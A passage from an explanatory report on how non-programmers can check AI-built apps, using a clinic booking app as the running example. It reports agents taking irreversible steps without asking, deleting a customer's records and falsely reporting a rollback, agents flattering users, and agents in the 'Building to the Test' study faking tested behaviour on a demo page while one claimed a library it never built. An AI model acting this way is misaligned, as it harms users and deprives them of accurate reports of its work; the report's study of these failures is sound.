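Under-escalation means taking a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking permission. It is similar to failing to ask a clarifying question, except that the agent fails to check an action instead of a requirement. It is useful to separate under-escalation from false reporting because they need different remedies. A confirmation step would address under-escalation, but it would not have corrected the false report about rollback.

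Access-rule failures fit this scheme less well. Its category for exposure of information, which made up 2.5 percent of the failures, mainly covers agents that reveal something themselves. In one example, an agent answered a question with the names and reservation times of real customers. At Moltbook, the app was giving out the data after the agent had finished building it.

### How often this happens, and to whom

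The Reddit percentages describe what people chose to write about, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues tested this by surveying 73 experienced users of AI agents. They first asked participants to recall a failure, then presented written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people judging each category. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how often participants had experienced it (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.03). The failures participants recalled were no better a guide to what they had experienced. For example, 13 of 16 people had met an agent that flattered them excessively, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted.

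Only one of 14 participants reported an exposure of information. Exposures may be rare, or people may seldom find out about them. For example, someone whose booking app had been open to strangers for a year without knowing it would report no exposure. The survey gives some support to the second explanation, because participants rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice.

Case reports don't show how often apps expose or delete data. Exposures become known when researchers look for them, deletions when the victim has an audience, and nobody has counted the apps that hold sensitive data and protect it properly. Red Access found its 2,000 apps through searches, so dividing that number by 380,000 would not give the share of vibe-coded apps that leak. The 91 percent that Deng and colleagues found is a proper rate for their sample, but it measures flaws that an attacker could exploit,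 not actual attacks.

None of this evidence shows whether non-programmers fare worse than professionals. Finding out would require having both groups build similar apps with the same tools, then auditing the results. The known cases mostly involve people with some connection to the software industry, and 45 percent of the participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues were software engineers. Professionals would probably notice a missing access rule more often. But they tend to give agents access to larger and more valuable systems, as PocketOS did, so an agent that acts without asking may do them more harm.

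The published accounts don't report a ruling by any court or regulator on who was responsible. Lovable, Replit and Base44 said their customers were responsible for who could see an app's data. Replit accepted the blame when its agent deleted a customer's records. Crane divided the blame in his case among several companies. Lemkin and Crane were able to get public attention. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI, and the platform's chief executive responded personally in both cases. A physiotherapist who lost a few hundred appointments would probably have to rely on the ordinary support desk.

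## How can someone who cannot read code check what was built?

The best time to look for such faults is before any real client signs in, while the app holds only made-up records. The physiotherapist can't read the code, but can question the agent, try actions that should fail, and find out what the app builder protects by default.

### Asking the agent what it assumed

An agent will list its assumptions if the user asks, but the list may be full of jargon. For the booking app, a better request would ask for effects that a person could notice: "List every choice you made that I did not ask for. For each one, describe what a client, a stranger or I could see or do as a result, and give one realistic alternative."

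| The choice in technical terms | The same choice as a consequence |
|---|---|
| Authenticated users have read access to the notes table | Any client who signs in can read every client's notes |
| Appointments persist in local storage | An appointment booked on a phone does not appear on a laptop |
| Deletes cascade from clients to notes | Deleting a client also erases all the notes about them |
| No unique constraint on slots | Two clients can book the same slot if they press the button at the same moment |

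The physiotherapist needs no training to object to the entries on the right. The wording of follow-up questions also matters. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) warns that AI models tend to agree with the user, and recommends questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. "Who can read the notes?" is therefore safer than "The notes are private, aren't they?"

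The list will probably be incomplete. Wu tested this with AssumptionMiner, a tool that has a model examine finished code and list every decision the prompt did not require. The test used the 180 small programming tasks described earlier and scored each list from 0 to 1 for completeness and accuracy combined. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 for noticing that the code contained a certain kind of choice, but 0.66 for naming the actual decision. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had written the reference list. Models did worst on choices about security and storage, which matter most to a clinic, though the tasks contained only 13 of these.

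Some entries were also false. In one case, a model listed the assumption that logins expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry. A programmer could check the code and remove the entry, but the physiotherapist would wrongly believe the software had this protection.

Correcting an assumption can introduce new errors. When Wu's tool rewrote only the code connected to a revised assumption, 17 percent of the resulting programs were not valid code, mostly because another part still depended on the old assumption. When a model edited the whole program, the result was always valid code, but Wu did not test whether it did what it should. After any correction, the physiotherapist would need to try the rest of the app again.

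### Do users spot the wrong entries?

The best evidence that such lists help comes from programmers. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested Aporia, a tool that asks yes/no questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" and keeps the answers in a running list. Fourteen programmers each added two features to a website for managing conference papers, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code, both using the same model.

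Afterwards, without looking at the code or the website, the participants described the rules they had built, such as who could see which parts of a paper. Their descriptions contradicted the code on 4.7 percent of points with Aporia and 12.1 percent with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code let those users open the paper. The physiotherapist could easily make the same mistake about the notes.

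Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because participants also answered many more questions with Aporia and made about three times as many decisions overall. It also measured whether people knew what their software did, not whether they could spot an assumption that would harm somebody.

No published study appears to have given non-technical users a plain-language list of an app's assumptions and counted how many wrong ones they caught. In the closest study, by Virk and Liu, marketing and sales staff often missed flaws in plain-language accounts of data analyses. Some participants were much better than others at judging the alternatives they saw, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference. The physiotherapist might do better, because an assumption like "Any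 client can read every client's notes" is easier to judge than a statistical method. But the web-browsing study described earlier found that showing people an agent's assumptions could make them more confident without making them more accurate, so the safest use of the list is to decide what to test.

### Five checks for the booking app

An acceptance check tests whether the finished software does what the user wanted, and it states an action and the expected result. The physiotherapist should write the checks before the agent builds anything, because at that point the expected results can come only from how the clinic works. Once an app is on the screen, it is tempting to accept whatever the app does.

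These five checks use two made-up clients, Anna and Ben. A private browser window lets the physiotherapist stay signed in as both at once.

| Action | Expected result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in as Ben and look for Anna's notes. Then paste in the web address of the page where the physiotherapist reads them. | Ben sees nothing about Anna | Any client can read the notes, or the app merely hides the link |
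| Book 10:00 as Anna, reload the page, then sign in as Anna on another device. | The booking is there each time | The app confirms bookings without saving them, or saves them on one device only |
| Open Anna's 10:00 booking in two tabs and cancel it in the first. Book 10:00 as Ben. Then press "Cancel" in Anna's second tab. | Ben still has the appointment | The app cancels whatever is in the slot, not Anna's own booking |
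| Open the free 11:00 slot as both clients. Book it as Anna, then as Ben without reloading. | The app refuses Ben | The app does not check the slot again before saving |
| At 9:00, try to cancel an appointment for 15:00 the same day. | The app refuses and asks the client to phone | The agent assumed clients can cancel at any time, or wrote a 24-hour limit and never connected it |

Most of these checks test whether the app refuses or remembers something, which an ordinary trial booking doesn't do. The physiotherapist doesn't need to know whether a failure comes from a wrong assumption or a coding mistake. A report like "Ben cancelled at 9:00 for 15:00, and the app allowed it" gives the agent enough to start on.

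A pass is less informative than a failure. The first check covers only what a client can reach through the app's pages, and someone with technical knowledge could still send a request straight to the database. In the fourth check, the app has saved Anna's booking before Ben presses the button, so an app could pass and still give both of them the slot if they pressed at the same moment. None of the five checks involves a holiday, so an app that ignores holidays would pass them all.

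The physiotherapist should repeat the checks after every change, since new features often break rules that the software followed before. Doing this by hand is tedious, but an agent can turn the checks into automatic tests that run each time.

The evidence for writing expectations down first is indirect. In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, doing so reduced errors because it gave the model better instructions, not because it helped people test the result.

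### A teacher tests a school-trips app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* shows what hands-on testing can find. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, wanted an app to manage school trips. She had no background in software development and had relied on her co-author, the database specialist Christian Mancas, whenever she needed an app.

She wrote most of a long specification in Romanian, with rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 pupils, no pupils born before 2014, and no pupil in two classes in the same year. Her co-author added four technical requirements, mostly about how the tables should connect and how the app should store its data. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes.

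Testing took the two of them more than 24 hours, about 200 times as long. He examined the database design, the queries and the backup file, and she tested how the app behaved. He also spent about four hours building his own version for comparison.

Many of the rules worked. The app refused to enrol a child twice in a class, for example, and offered only pupils from the right class for each trip. But the pair also found these faults:

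| What they tried or saw | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Typing a birth date instead of picking it from the calendar | The app accepted any date, even one in the future, though the calendar blocked dates that were too early |
| Correcting a pupil's birth date | The displayed age did not change |
| Moving a 2025 class's trip to another year | The app accepted 2030 and even the year 1 |
| Entering the same trip twice | The app accepted both entries |
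| Opening the list of pupils who had not paid on time | It showed every pupil registered for a trip |
| Reading the table of trip totals | Each heading was one column out of place |

Nobody needed to read code to notice any of these faults. The birth-date fault shows why it helps to test a rule through every route into the app. The specification stated the rule and the calendar enforced it, so someone who tested only the calendar would have concluded that the rule worked. The physiotherapist's late-cancellation check has the same weakness if clients can also cancel through a link in an email.

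The trip dates were a different kind of problem, because the specification never said that a class's trips must fall within its school year, which a teacher would take for granted. The pair deliberately left out the rule against duplicate trips to see whether the tool would add it, and it did not.

One case is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that almost anybody can build software this way, and Cristina Mancas was an unusually well-prepared beginner. She was skilled in the database program Microsoft Access, had completed Google's online AI course, and had an expert to help her write and test. The specification was also for a single-user app, so the case provides no evidence about whether a non-technical user would find a faulty access rule. The paper left the repairs for later work.

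### Why an agent's own tests can repeat its mistake

The agent could do much of this testing itself, but tests that share its wrong assumption can also get in the way of a correction. Suppose the agent assumes that clients can cancel at any time. Working from its own code, it writes a test that passes only if a client can cancel an hour before an appointment. When the physiotherapist later asks for a 24-hour limit and the agent adds it, that test will fail even though the app is now correct. The agent then has to work out whether the new limit or the old test is wrong.

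Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a model lock in a fault, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They took 145 past changes to three professional open-source projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave a model the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but not the correct version, and had it write tests for the change. Between 8 and 17 percent of the tests locked in the fault. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it, and most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. After several more changes to the code, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that had locked in a fault still did so.

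The method made it hard for tests to reveal a fault, because the model had up to six attempts to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues copied this step from existing test-generation tools, so it reflects how those tools work. An agent that treated a failed test as a possible bug could do better. The faults were also small artificial changes, not misunderstandings of a request.

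A model that writes tests from the requirements alone can't copy mistakes from the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested five models on ten real bugs. The models wrote the expected behaviour from plain-language requirements, without seeing the program, and their answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program under test. Ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the requirements themselves. Still, the result suggests that the physiotherapist should ask the agent to turn the five checks into tests before it writes the app.

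It is hard to tell where a project's tests came from just by knowing that they exist. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose makers described them as vibe-coded. Of these, 52.8 percent contained tests, close to the 57 percent in a comparison group of similar projects. Among the vibe-coded projects created in October and November 2026, the figure was 72.2 percent. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents may now write tests without being asked, but they did not assess whether the tests were any good. Users may therefore be seeing more messages that all tests have passed without learning any more from them.

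### What happens when the agent can see the checks

Giving the agent good checks helps, but it may then concentrate on passing them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that programmers can reuse in other software. They prepared 222 tests of how the table should behave in a browser. In six of the 18 runs, the agents did not have these tests and wrote their own. Those agents delivered real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong.

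In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests but not read them. Eleven ran them and ended up passing 221 or 222. The twelfth never ran them and passed 161.

However, in seven of those 12 runs, the agent had built some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused. One agent said it had delivered the table with sorting and resizing, although the project contained no library. Telling agents that the tests were only an aid did not reliably prevent this.

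For the physiotherapist, the first result probably matters more. The table on the demonstration page would have worked almost perfectly for someone using it, though programmers hoping to reuse its parts would have been disappointed. But a similar shortcut could hurt a clinic. If the check covers only the page where the notes appear, an agent might protect that page and leave the notes visible in the search results. So it makes sense to give the agent most of the checks and hold back a few variations, such as searching for Anna's name while signed in as Ben.

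### Stating expectations by clicking

*FlowCheck*, the source of the 23 failures described earlier, presents a tool that lets users state what an app should do without writing anything. The app opens with an extra panel on top. The user clicks on a button, then on whatever should change when somebody presses it, and can combine or exclude effects with "and", "or" and "not". The tool turns these clicks into a formal rule. For the shop whose discount never reached the total, the rule would be

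P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here A is the user's action, w means the program writes a new value, and r means it reads one. The formula means that whenever the user presses "Apply", the program must change the total using the contents of the promo-code box. The 1 means this must happen on every path through the code, and a 0 would mean it must never happen. The current tool only handles "always" and "never", although the notation looks like probability.

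FlowCheck then uses CodeQL, a program that converts code into a searchable database of its parts and the paths between them. For this rule it makes three checks:

1. At least one path from the button leads to code that changes the total.
2. No path from the button ends without changing the total.
3. The new value comes from the promo-code box.

The shop fails the check because its code changes only the success message. The check does not run the app or use an AI model to judge the result, so the same code and rule always give the same answer.

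To test FlowCheck, the researchers used Claude Code to make four small apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each app and planted 30 faults in total. FlowCheck found all 30 and raised no false alarms. When the researchers asked AI models to look for bugs in the same code, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 26 with the most detailed prompt. Each model had only one attempt per prompt, so the exact gap is uncertain.

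Models often missed faults that affected only one path. In the Airbnb copy, for example, the total cost updated for up to four guests but not for larger groups. Someone testing by hand with two guests would also have missed this fault. The tool's main advantage over the five acceptance checks is that it follows every path from a button, not just the one the user happens to try.

The researchers planted the faults specifically to break rules they had already written, so the perfect score shows only that the tool enforces its rules accurately, not that a user would think of the right ones. The tool could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures found in the earlier apps.

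FlowCheck is weakest on exact values, timing and actions such as dragging. It can confirm that a discount code affects the total, but not that the discount is 10 percent. It also cannot fully check apps built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks for web pages, so the researchers made their test apps without them. If an app keeps its records in an online database, FlowCheck can confirm that "Book" sends the booking there, but not what the database does with it. Its language also has no obvious way to state that Ben must not see Anna's notes.

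The evaluation included no non-programmers, so it doesn't show whether they would find the panel easy to use or understand a failed rule. The researchers plan a study with vibe coders. Models can write the rules too, but more than half of Claude's attempts were invalid, mostly because of wrong names or syntax. Writing rules first helped the models find more of the seven faults in the Amazon copy. Claude's count rose from five to six, DeepSeek's from three to five and Gemini's from three to four. But if a model writes the rules from the app's code, it may repeat assumptions in the code, just as it can with tests.

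### Protection that comes with the platform

The methods so far depend on the user thinking of the right question. An app builder can also protect users who don't, and the physiotherapist can test each protection with made-up records.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | How to test it without reading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps are private until the owner publishes them | Strangers opening a tool meant for colleagues | One signed-in client reading another's notes | Open the address in a private window without signing in |
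| Test data is separate from live data | Building work that changes real records | Faults in the published version, or an agent that has access to both | Add an appointment in the preview and look for it in the published app |
| The platform keeps backups in a separate place | Permanent loss of records | Leaks, and damage that nobody notices until the good copies have expired | Delete a made-up client and restore the record |
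| An automatic scan looks for security faults | Common mistakes, such as a missing access rule | A rule that exists but lets in the wrong people | Run the scan, then sign in as a second client |

The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from the incidents described earlier, which do not show how many losses the safeguards have since prevented. Safeguards can also fail, as PocketOS's test environment and Lovable's first security scan did. Unless somebody has stated that a colleague covering in August should see the notes and that clients should not, no scan can check whether the software follows that rule.

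Defaults also differ between companies and can change, so a help page may not describe what the physiotherapist's own app does today. The private-window test checks the app itself and takes less than a minute.

### When to pay for an expert

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to match the amount of review to the risk. A prototype or an internal tool without sensitive data needs less review than software that handles logins, personal information or critical infrastructure. The Centre says vibe coding makes programming more accessible, but secure and reliable software for real use still requires technical expertise.

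By that standard, the booking app needs an expert because it has both client logins and health notes, while a page that only shows the clinic's opening hours hardly does. The expert could focus on what the physiotherapist can't test well by clicking, such as whether the database itself refuses a request for somebody else's notes, how the app stores passwords, and whether an agent can reach the backups. The list of assumptions and the acceptance checks would save the expert some time and explain how the clinic works, which an outsider wouldn't know.

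If an expert costs too much, the physiotherapist can also keep the most sensitive data out of the app. The app could handle only bookings, while the notes stay in the records system the clinic already uses. A faulty access rule in the app could still reveal who has an appointment, but not what the physiotherapist wrote about them.
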